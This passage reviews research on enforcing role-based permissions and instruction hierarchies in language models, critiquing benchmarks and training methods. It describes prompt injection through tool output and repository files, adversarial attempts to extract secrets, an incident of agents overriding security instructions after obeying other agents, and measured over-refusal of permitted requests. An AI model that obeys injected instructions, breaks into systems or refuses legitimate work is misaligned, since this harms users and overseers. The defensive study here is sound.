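To apply a manager's inherited permissions, a model must identify which roles rank above others. Almheiri and colleagues tested three ways of writing a role: a number that shows its place in the hierarchy ("1.1" for a direct subordinate of "1"), a job title, and the full path of titles from the chief executive down. Models refused 9.1% of legitimate requests when roles were written as numbers and 5.0% when they were written as job titles. The researchers suggest that language models have trouble generalising upwards, for example from "1.1 may see this" to "1 may see this".

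The evidence for this is thin, though it would be an important limitation. Each average covers 12 training runs with a single seed, and two of the 12 account for about two thirds of the difference. Both trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly in the flat organisation, where the only step up is to the chief executive. The numbering may also have contributed, because "1" stood for the chief executive and "1.0" for instructions open to everyone.

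Most of the reported difference in false permits between numbers and job titles arises because only the job-title rate includes non-existent roles, which are easy to refuse. The reported rates are 26.2% with numbers and 18.8% with job titles, but for real roles alone they are 26.2% and 24.6%. Several columns of the results for full paths are identical to those for job titles, which looks like a copying error, so it is hard to conclude anything from the full-path results.

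### Why a new instruction is not a held-out cell

Half of the test items use instructions that were not in training, and the other half reword training instructions. The best models were only slightly less accurate on the new instructions. ModernBERT Large scored 89.2% on new instructions and 90.8% on reworded ones, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.2% and 90.7%. Some generators lost more, up to 7.6 points on Dolly. These results show that the models do more than memorise sentences, but not that they can handle combinations of role and permission that were not in training.

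A permission covers many instructions, so a new instruction, just like a paraphrase, can fall under a combination of role and permission that is already in the training data. For example, "What was the click-through rate last month?" and "Which advert got the most clicks?" both ask to read marketing figures. To make that combination new for a marketing associate, a tester would have to remove from training every example of the associate asking about marketing figures.

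A reworded instruction, however, may come with a role that never appeared with the original instruction in training. In training, only one real role is refused each instruction, but in the deep organisation 17 of the 20 roles may not ask a team member's question, since only the team member, the manager and the chief executive have access. If the test role is drawn at random from those 17, it probably never appeared with that instruction in training. Almheiri and colleagues do not report these cases separately, and the model may still have learned from other instructions that the role lacks access to that kind of information.

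Their procedure omits one set of role and question combinations from training. The training examples grant access only up to the immediate superior, so none has the chief executive asking a team member's question, two levels down. Inheritance determines the answer, so these combinations are properly held out. But every training example with the chief executive is a grant, so a model can answer all the held-out combinations correctly by always granting the chief executive's requests. It is also unclear how many such requests the test contains.

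A small change would make this design a better test: removing from training every example in which the marketing manager asks a marketing associate's questions, while keeping the other 14 pairs of manager and team member. Training would still show the manager and the associate's questions separately. With numbered roles, the input would also show that "1.1" is above "1.1.1". The model would then have to apply the inheritance it had learned from the other pairs to a new one. The questions would need to make clear which role they belong to, and a matching set of requests from the wrong manager would show whether the model grants managers everything.

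### Policies supplied with each request

Klisura and colleagues, whose final version was published in March 2026, used questions about databases because an ordinary program can compute the correct decision. They defined four roles for each of 153 databases from the Spider collection and 80 from the BIRD collection. The first role may read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of every table, and the fourth very little. A request is permitted if the role may read all the tables and columns needed to answer it.

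They compared three systems. In the first, one model reads the policy and either writes a database query or refuses. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it against the policy. In the third, a model fine-tuned with LoRA does the whole task alone. The main measure is an F1 score for refusals:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision P is the share of refusals that were correct, and recall R is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, so 1 − R is the false permit rate. The table shows F1 for models prompted without worked examples and for the two fine-tuned models.

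| Model | Spider, alone | Spider, checked | Spider, fine-tuned | BIRD, alone | BIRD, checked | BIRD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | – | 0.701 | 0.852 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.832 | 0.883 | – | 0.757 | 0.851 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

Checking helped every model. Fine-tuning did even better on Spider, where Mistral had a false permit rate of 7%, but it helped much less on BIRD. Klisura and colleagues had trained the models only on Spider, and BIRD has more complex databases and longer policies. On BIRD, the fine-tuned Mistral let through 19% of forbidden requests, and 44% of its refusals were wrong. A model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 0.667 if half of the requests are forbidden, as about half were in the training data.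 If the BIRD test had the same balance, both fine-tuned models scored slightly worse on it than a model that refuses everything.

The two-step system's performance depended on which model checked the queries. When Llama or Mistral replaced GPT-4o-mini, the checker in the main comparison, F1 on Spider fell to between 0.58 and 0.77. Without worked examples, Llama and Mistral caught 93% to 96% of forbidden requests, but they refused so often that nearly half of their refusals were wrong. Fine-tuning a small model therefore worked far better than instructing it to verify queries.

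The final test of the fine-tuned models used new questions and new pairings of database and role. It tests held-out combinations in a narrow sense, because a model might have seen a database with the second role in training and with the third role only at test. But the input states the new role's permissions, and nothing the model learned about the other roles would tell it the answer. The results on Spider show that a fine-tuned model can apply a policy it hasn't seen before, but they don't show that it can infer a permission that the policy leaves out.

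Role names may also have helped, as they did in the dataset that Shu and Lin built from the same material. The first role can read everything in every database, so a model that recognises the role's name can decide its requests without a policy.

Klisura and colleagues also grouped BIRD's policies by length, with averages of about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. As policies got longer, F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.69 for the two-step system and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned Mistral. The decline is plausible, but some of the reported figures for long policies are inconsistent. The two-step system is reported to have both refused 97.4% of forbidden requests and permitted 33% of them. The fine-tuned model's F1 of 0.55 is higher than both its reported precision and its reported recall, which is impossible. Fine-tuning also cut off every input at 4,096 tokens, and a policy of 22,700 characters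 is roughly 5,700 tokens, so the model never trained on complete policies of that length. If the same limit applied during testing, part of the policy may have been missing then too.

GPT-4o-mini performed better when it was told to reason before deciding. Without that instruction, its F1 on Spider fell from 0.832 to 0.743 in the first system (with worked examples) and from 0.877 to 0.798 in the second. The fine-tuned models did not have this advantage because they were trained to output only a query or a refusal. Smaller models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway.

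### Writing out the authorisation

Li and colleagues made the reasoning part of the training. Their method attaches permission labels to users, questions, documents and software tools. A request is allowed if the user's labels include all those it requires:

C_q ∪ C_e ∪ C_g ⊆ C_u

C_q, C_e and C_g are the labels of the question, the documents and the tools, and C_u is the set of labels the user has. Before answering, the model writes which labels the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. For a biology question from a user cleared only for chemistry, it would name the two subjects, state that they don't match and refuse.

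The training examples cover users with the right labels, users with only wrong or insufficient labels, and members of the public, who have none. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on five datasets. Two consist of exam questions, and the label is the question's subject, which the model has to identify. In two others, the label is a document title that appears in the input. The fifth contains mobile phone commands.

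All three models refused nearly 100% of unauthorised requests across the datasets. On WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at most 0.14% of requests from users with the wrong label got through. Qwen let through 6.5% of requests from members of the public, and the other two models let through none. These rates are far lower than those Almheiri and colleagues reported, but the task is also much more regular, because a single rule with no exceptions covers every label.

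Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method lowered accuracy for authorised users by 3 to 10 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, but changed it by less than one point on phone commands. Some of the loss on MMLU may come from the model assigning questions to the wrong subject and then refusing users who were entitled to the answers.

Two further experiments suggest that the model's final answer depends on the reasoning steps it writes. In the first, the researchers compared the model's internal vectors for permitted and forbidden requests and found that they overlapped at the end of the prompt and separated only after the model had written its reasoning. In the second, they inserted a single false statement into one step of the model's reasoning about a legitimate request. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, whichever step they changed.

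SudoLM, an older method in the comparison, also puts permission labels in the prompt but has no written steps. It refused most requests from the public on WMDP, which looks like access control, but it answered between 79% and 100% of requests from users with the *wrong* label. It had apparently learned to check only whether the user had any label. The comparison may be unfair to SudoLM, because Li and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of 0.000005, and their own method failed to learn to tell right labels from wrong ones on Llama even at the higher rate of 0.00001. However, they report searching for the best rate for each method.

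CovidQA, one of the datasets used by Li and colleagues, must contain many new label combinations, although they did not deliberately withhold any from training. Its 1,234 labels form about 1.5 million pairs of a user's label and a different document label, but it has only 1,252 training questions. Unless the simulated users held hundreds of labels each, nearly all of these pairs were absent from training. A model that reliably refuses the absent pairs has generalised beyond the pairs in its training data.

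The models have been shown to handle unseen label pairs only when the correct answer is a denial. For a user with a single label, a request is allowed when the user's label is identical to the request's, and training is meant to include these matching pairs. A model could therefore get a perfect score by memorising the permitted pairs and refusing everything else. The models probably learned to check whether the two labels are equal, which would work for new pairs, but the test can't distinguish between these two strategies.

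The phone commands would allow a better test. Each tool has one label for the kind of object it uses (system, information or communication) and another for whether it reads or writes, and the model checks the two separately. A tester could remove from the training data every example in which a user may write communications, but keep examples of users who may read communications and users who may write system settings. The rule would still determine the correct decision for each held-out example, and the held-out set would include requests that should be permitted.

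### Separate adapters

A model that was never trained on restricted material doesn't need to learn when to withhold it. Jayaraman and colleagues divide an organisation's data into domains, each a set of records that require the same credentials, and train one LoRA adapter per domain. A program outside the model checks the user's credentials and switches on only the adapters for the domains that user may access. Because the program only looks up permissions, a new role needs no training if adapters for its data already exist.

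Permissions are harder to enforce when a user may access several domains. The researchers tried three solutions. One switches on several adapters at once and averages their effects, another merges the adapters' weights into one, and the third trains a new adapter on the combined data. Only the first two test untrained combinations, because they use no adapter that was trained on those domains together.

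The utility gap measures how much more accurately a model answers the same questions with the right adapters than with adapters for other domains. A large gap means the right adapters contribute knowledge the others lack. The table gives the gap for Llama 3.1 8B when a user has access to two domains.

| Dataset | Adapters averaged | Adapters merged | Trained on both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
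| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Training on both domains was best every time, and its gap on SimpleQA was about three times as large as either alternative's. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between the adapters. Averaging failed catastrophically beyond two domains, and merging also got worse as the number of domains grew. Training on every combination avoids the interference, but ten domains have 1,023 combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that a real organisation would use only some of them, though each would still need its own training run.

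These results concern what information a model contains, not how it decides whether to answer. A merged adapter may answer the accountant-recruiter's questions badly, but it contains nothing from the legal department. This guarantee covers only what fine-tuning added. When Li and colleagues tested the approach on exam questions, the models still answered unauthorised users, because they had already learned many of the answers in pretraining and had never learned to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B got 48% of the WMDP questions right before any fine-tuning. The approach therefore suits a company's private records better than general knowledge that the company wants to restrict.

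Other systems fall between these. Almheiri and colleagues describe AdapterSwap as also linking access levels to separate adapters and combining them when a request arrives, so interference could be a problem there too. sudoLLM, a different system from SudoLM, adds a secret bias to the input based on the user's identity. A user with a new combination of roles would presumably need either a new bias or a rule for combining existing ones.

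### Learned decisions or a lookup

There is little reason to let a language model make the final decision about whether a database query is allowed. Klisura and colleagues produced their correct labels with a program that compares the tables and columns in a query with the role's permissions. The same check can run on any query the model writes, and it would catch every unauthorised column however long the policy is. The model can still write a query that fails to answer the question, but it can't use that query to read forbidden data. Klisura and colleagues similarly expect hybrid systems, in which the model handles the language and a separate component enforces access, to be safer and more useful.

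Requests in ordinary language are harder, because a program can't look up a permission until something has identified which one the request needs. Li and colleagues compared their method with a system of this kind, which used a small RoBERTa classifier to identify the subject of each exam question. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the system lowered authorised users' accuracy by 0.6 to 2.5 points on the three subjects of WMDP. On the 57 subjects of MMLU, it lowered accuracy by 13 to 14 points, more than their own method did. A larger classifier might do better.

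When the policy changes, an administrator can add a role or withdraw a permission by editing the lookup table, and the change applies to every request at once. By contrast, Almheiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to add or modify roles after fine-tuning. A model that composed permissions reliably might reduce this problem, because it could work out a new role's remaining permissions from a few statements about that role. Until a study tests models on combinations of roles and permissions withheld from training, a company that fine-tunes a model on its policy would have to check each new role's permissions one by one.

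## Permissions stated in the prompt and priority between instruction sources

When the policy is in the prompt, a model doesn't have to remember it, so its errors must come from how it reads, applies or combines the rules. This makes prompting a useful comparison for fine-tuning. Suppose a model fine-tuned on the 48 training cells of the 64-cell matrix wrongly refuses the accountant's request for bank statements. A tester can prompt the original model with the same 48 decisions and the department rule. If the original model also refuses, memory can't be the only problem. If it permits the request, the fine-tuned model probably failed to store or retrieve something, as Gemini did with facts it could use only when they were in the prompt.

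The comparison works only if the prompt omits the same cells as the training set, because a model given all 64 cells can look up the answer. Most published tests include every permission the user has in the prompt, so they measure only how well models apply a stated policy.

### Several permissions at once

Even when a policy is complete, a model may have to combine several permissions to decide a single request. Klisura and colleagues took some of their prompts from OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark designed to test this. A panel of professionals selected its 40 types of permission, such as budget limits and regional restrictions, from about 70 drafts. Given a user's permissions and a request, the model must answer "full", "partial" or "rejected". "Partial" is for requests that are acceptable except for some detail, such as the location.

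Users hold one permission in the easy set, three in the medium set and five in the hard set, though respai-lab's description of the data lists one or two for the easy set. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Models | Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models, 4 to 24 billion weights | accuracy | 46–66% | 24–49% | 13–22% |
| GPT-4.1 | F1, average of the three answers | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
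| Gemini 2.5 Pro | F1, average of the three answers | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The steep decline doesn't show that combining permissions is hard in itself. Mistral Small 3.1, the best of the ten open models, got 66% right with one permission. If it read each permission correctly 66% of the time, independently of the others, it would read all three correctly 0.66³ ≈ 29% of the time and all five 13% of the time. It scored 49% with three permissions and 22% with five, although some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

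Another problem with the hard set is how low the scores are. If the three answers are about equally common, a model that always gives the same answer scores about 33%, which is better than any of the ten models did. A model that merely failed to understand the rules should also score about that. Scores this low suggest either a systematic error that the models share or many wrong reference answers. Mistral Small 3.1 wrote the test cases, yet its answers matched only 22% of the reference answers in the hard set. Experts rated the explanations for all 20,000 hard cases and had about 750 corrected, so wrong reference answers may not fully explain the low scores, but the hard-set results are weak evidence either way.

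### Database queries in 2026

A benchmark from July 2026 has more reliable labels, because a program computes them. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, combined questions about 53 databases with five to nine roles per database, which makes 21,502 pairs of question and role. A language model drafted the roles and their permissions, and four people reviewed them. A request is allowed if

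Perm(Y\*) ⊆ Πᵣ

where Y\* is the reference query that answers the question, Perm(Y\*) is the set of columns and operations it needs, and Πᵣ is the set that role r may use. The model receives the question, the database's structure and the role's policy, and must either refuse or write a query. Like Klisura and colleagues, who compared prompting, a separate checking step and LoRA, Fei and colleagues used questions from Spider and BIRD. They added LiveSQLBench, which also has commands that change data.

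The table gives violations and over-refusals as percentages of *all* requests, without any fine-tuning.

| Model | Spider: violations | Spider: over-refusals | BIRD: violations | BIRD: over-refusals | LiveSQLBench: violations | LiveSQLBench: over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 17.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 26.8 | 6.1 |
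| DeepSeek V3.2, coder | 33.6 | 0.6 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 45.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 36.9 | 0.5 | 56.2 | 0.1 | 59.4 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.2 | 0.0 | 66.4 | 0.0 | 72.9 | 2.6 |

The policy forbids about 47% of the requests on Spider, 65% on BIRD and 76% on LiveSQLBench. GPT-5 therefore violated the policy on roughly 6%, 16% and 23% of the forbidden requests, respectively. Gemma never refused a request on Spider or BIRD. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but a strong model with the whole policy in its prompt was far from reliable on complicated databases.

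Some violations would not expose data. In these cases, the model should have refused but instead wrote a query that uses only permitted columns and answers a different question. These make up about 65% of GPT-5 mini's violations on BIRD. They are still errors in the permission decision, because the model didn't detect that the role lacked access.

The two DeepSeek variants suggest that reasoning before the decision helps a great deal. But training a model to reason about queries isn't enough. Snowflake-R1-7B, which is specialised in writing queries, had about the same violation rate on Spider as the model it was built from (48.7% compared with 49.7%). In one case it reasoned correctly that a request required changing records, which the role was not allowed to do, and then wrote a query that only read them.

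Fei and colleagues also report that violations increase with query difficulty. On BIRD, GPT-5's rate rose from 9.4% on simple questions to 13.3% on the hardest. But harder questions need more columns, so the policy forbids more of them. A small Qwen model that never refused had violation rates of 61% and 81% on the same two groups, which roughly indicates how many requests were forbidden. As a share of these rates, GPT-5's rate hardly changed (15% and 16%), Claude's fell, and that of DeepSeek's coder variant rose from 73% to 86%. The stronger models seem to have had little more trouble applying the policy to complicated queries than to simple ones.

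Leaving forbidden columns out of the prompt lowered the DeepSeek coder's violation rate on BIRD from 49.9% to 40.1% but raised GPT-5 mini's from 12.7% to 26.8%. GPT-5 mini more often guessed the names of hidden columns or wrote a query that didn't answer the question. Without the forbidden columns, the prompt no longer shows clearly that the request needs something the role may not see.

Fine-tuning shifted the errors from violations to refusals. Fei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on roles and questions for Spider's training databases, and its violation rate on other Spider databases fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. On LiveSQLBench, whose databases were new and more complex, it fell from about 60% to 9.4%. But the fine-tuned model refused more than a third of the permitted requests on Spider and about two thirds on LiveSQLBench. Training had apparently made it more cautious but not much better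 at telling permitted requests from forbidden ones. Putting two to six worked examples in the prompt didn't consistently help either.

### The instruction hierarchy

Many chat models are also trained to follow a simple order of authority that isn't tied to any particular organisation. A conversation can contain a system message from the company that provides the model, a developer message from whoever built the application, messages from the user, and output from tools such as a search engine. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank user instructions and user instructions outrank tool output. OpenAI later placed developer messages between system and user messages.

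Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule step by step. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, starting with the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the system message specifies English and the user asks for a short answer, the model should give a short answer in English. If a web page in the tool output then contains an instruction to answer in French, no response can satisfy all three instructions, so the model should ignore the one on the web page.

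This hierarchy is simpler than most permission matrices because a single ranking decides every conflict. A model that has learned that system messages outrank user messages, and that user messages outrank tool output, could infer that system messages outrank tool output. It needs only one score per source to decide which source takes priority, just as an additive model can represent a clearance policy. Success here would therefore be little evidence that a model can generalise department rules.

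Because the system message normally comes first, a model might also learn to respond to an instruction's position instead of its source. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these two cues in 14 open-weight models. Claude Opus 5 agents followed the researchers' guide to write 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions, such as five ways of capitalising a field name. The researchers reviewed the scenarios and moved the same text between sources and positions.

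When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later instruction in most cases. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, followed the policy in most cases. Yet in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. A test of learned authority therefore needs to vary the order of the sources, for the same reason that a permission test needs to shuffle role names.

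### Privilege levels set at run time

Four fixed sources can't represent an organisation with many ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) proposed stating the ranks in the prompt instead. A tag gives each instruction a numbered privilege level, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the lower number.

Their benchmark has 853 tasks. In the coding half, the model writes a short program under 12 style instructions at 12 different levels. For example, level 4 may require double quotes around text and level 6 single quotes. The program must work and follow all six instructions that no higher-ranking one overrides. The researchers assigned the levels at random, so a model can't rely on its training to determine which instruction takes priority. It has to compare the numbers, much as it would compare a clearance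 level with a resource's sensitivity.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 39.4%. Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. In the coding half, GPT-5.4 scored 60.9% and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.3% and Opus 5 scored 50.4%. The two newer models ran with a different sampling setting, so small differences between them and the older models mean little.

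These scores are lower than they would be for single decisions because a task counts as a success only if the model follows every winning instruction. GPT-5.4 followed all six in 67.9% of the coding tasks. If its errors were independent, it followed each instruction about 94% of the time, since 0.94⁶ is about 0.69.

Zhang and colleagues also made versions of the coding tasks with fewer levels, always with six instructions to follow.

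| Levels | Instructions | Conflicting pairs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 9.8 |

Accuracy fell by 6.8 points for Qwen3.5 9B and by 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 between the easiest version, with six levels, and the hardest, with 12. Sonnet scored 39.1% on the hardest version, so it must have scored about 63% on the easiest. But the six-level version has no conflicts, so its levels don't affect the answer. The experiment shows that models do worse when they have more conflicts to resolve, but not whether having more levels is difficult in itself. Adding levels while keeping the number of conflicts fixed would answer that.

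Reasoning also helped here, with GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rising from 15.5% with reasoning switched off to 60.9% at the highest setting. This fits the earlier evidence on written steps, since the model has to sort instructions into groups, compare levels and then write the program.

The models were more sensitive to the format of the tags than they should have been. When higher numbers took priority instead of lower ones and the tags changed to match, GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points and Opus 4.6 lost 8.0. Changing the numbers slightly while keeping their order reversed the outcome of 3.7% to 17.1% of the tasks, depending on the model, though some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, an organisation that writes clearance levels into its prompts should test the exact notation it plans to use.

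### A type of conflict missing from training

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether the examples used to train the instruction hierarchy leave out a whole type of conflict. It cites as motivation a recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Some of the agents had wrongly treated messages from other agents as authority to override their security instructions.

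Chen and colleagues divide a task into goals, which state what to accomplish, and constraints, which restrict how. In "Summarise this paper in exactly three bullets", the summary is the goal and the number of bullets is a constraint. A lower-ranking message that asks for five bullets creates a conflict between constraints, and one that asks for a translation instead creates a conflict between goals. The researchers found conflicts between constraints, and between constraints and goals, in two existing training sets, OpenAI's IH-Challenge and NVIDIA's HieraSuite. Neither set had conflicts between two goals.

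Chen and colleagues filled the gap with artificial examples built from 99 text-processing instructions, such as reversing a text or removing its vowels, each with a short program that carries it out. One instruction goes in the system message and another in the user message, and each tells the model to process the other message. If the system message asks for the user message inside XML tags, and the user message asks for the system message with upper and lower case swapped, the correct response is the user message, unchanged, inside the tags. The 99 instructions form 99 × 98 = 9,702 ordered pairs. Removing those with empty or identical outputs left 9,544.

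They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it with LoRA and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. DPO minimises

L = −log σ(β[ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the response that obeys the system message and y⁻ the one that obeys the user. The term ρ(y) is the logarithm of how many times more probable response y has become since training began, β is 0.1, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y⁺ gains probability relative to y⁻.

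The researchers then tested the models on four existing benchmarks with more realistic tasks, six languages and conflicts involving tool output. They measured conflict resistance, a model's performance when a lower-ranking message interferes divided by its performance on the same task without interference. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Change in training | Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-12B-it |
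|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts added to the original model | conflict resistance | +34.3 | +19.4 |
| Goal conflicts added to the original model | performance without conflicts | +1.7 | −1.1 |
| Goal conflicts added to part of HieraSuite | conflict resistance | +18.0 | +10.5 |
| Goal conflicts added to part of HieraSuite | performance without conflicts | −0.2 | −0.9 |

Training on goal conflicts alone improved both models in all ten test categories, which is considerable transfer given that no real user would write the training exercises. In one case, Qwen was asked to analyse a software repository whose documentation contained an instruction to run an installer. The original model tried to run it, but the trained model summarised the repository and asked before running the installer.

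The evidence that the *type* of conflict matters is less clear. The HieraSuite subset had 6,306 examples and the combined set 15,850, about two and a half times as many, so part of the additional gain could come from training on more examples of any kind. A fairer comparison would add 9,544 conflicts of the types already in the subset. Conflict resistance is a ratio, and in a few cases it rose above 100%, meaning the model did better with interference than without it. Chen and colleagues regard this as over-defence and suggest adding examples without conflicts.

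Before training, six models gave exactly the right output on 9.7% to 55.0% of the artificial examples. Confusion about authority was not the main reason for these low scores. When a response matched neither instruction's correct output, most models had usually chosen the right task but made a mistake in carrying it out. Gemma was an exception, since the reported counts imply that it obeyed the user exactly in nearly a quarter of all cases, compared with fewer than 2% for Qwen3.5-9B. Training therefore had to improve both the choice of instruction and the accuracy of the output, and Gemma needed relatively more of the first than Qwen3.5-9B did.

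The older training sets include conflicts between goals and constraints and between different constraints, but none between different goals. This gap resembles the one in the 64-cell permission matrix test with the whole finance block removed, which pairs finance roles with other departments' resources, and finance resources with other departments' roles, but never finance roles with finance resources.

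However, Chen and colleagues trained on the missing block and tested mostly elsewhere, whereas a held-out test would leave the block out of training and then test on it. They trained on every suitable pair of their 99 instructions, so the results don't show how a model would handle an untrained pair. The benchmarks also differ from the training examples in subject, wording, language and message source at once. The original models' earlier training may already have included conflicts between goals.

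In the artificial examples, the system message always takes priority, so a model can learn to obey it and treat everything else as text to process. But in a permission matrix, the correct answer changes from one pair to the next.

### Generalisation in IH-Challenge

In March 2026, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI published results showing that a model can improve broadly without any training on conflicts between goals. They trained GPT-5 mini by reinforcement learning on simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, while a second model searched for user messages that would make GPT-5 mini break them. Programs checked the responses. Some tasks stated that the password was not confidential and counted a refusal as a failure, so that the model would not learn to refuse whenever a password appeared.

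Average performance on 16 benchmarks, which included attacks and subjects that were not in the training data, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, removing nearly two thirds of the failures. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, performance rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On a separate set of requests where the secret was not confidential, performance barely changed (91% before and 90% after), so the model had not simply become more inclined to refuse. Its win rate as a chatbot against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

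These gains can't be compared directly with those of Chen and colleagues, who used different models, training methods and measures. GPT-5 mini also started with much less room for improvement. The two studies are compatible if training on one set of conflicts carries over to many others but still leaves gaps that more varied examples can fill.

The OpenAI tests mainly introduced new attacks or subjects and kept the same ranking of sources. The results for separate pairs of sources are more informative about recombination.

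| Conflict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System and user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| System and developer | 86% | 86% |

The model improved at putting both higher-ranking sources above the user but did not improve at ranking those two against each other. If the training examples mostly set users against the other two, this result would be expected from a model that had learned to rank the user last without learning the full ranking. Learning only that would be reasonable, because "system outranks user" and "developer outranks user" don't determine whether system outranks developer. A proper test would train on conflicts between system and developer and between developer and user, which together imply that system outranks user. It would leave out every conflict between system and user, then test that pair with the messages in both orders. Because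 a pretrained chat model has already learned this ranking, the test would need invented sources with neutral names.
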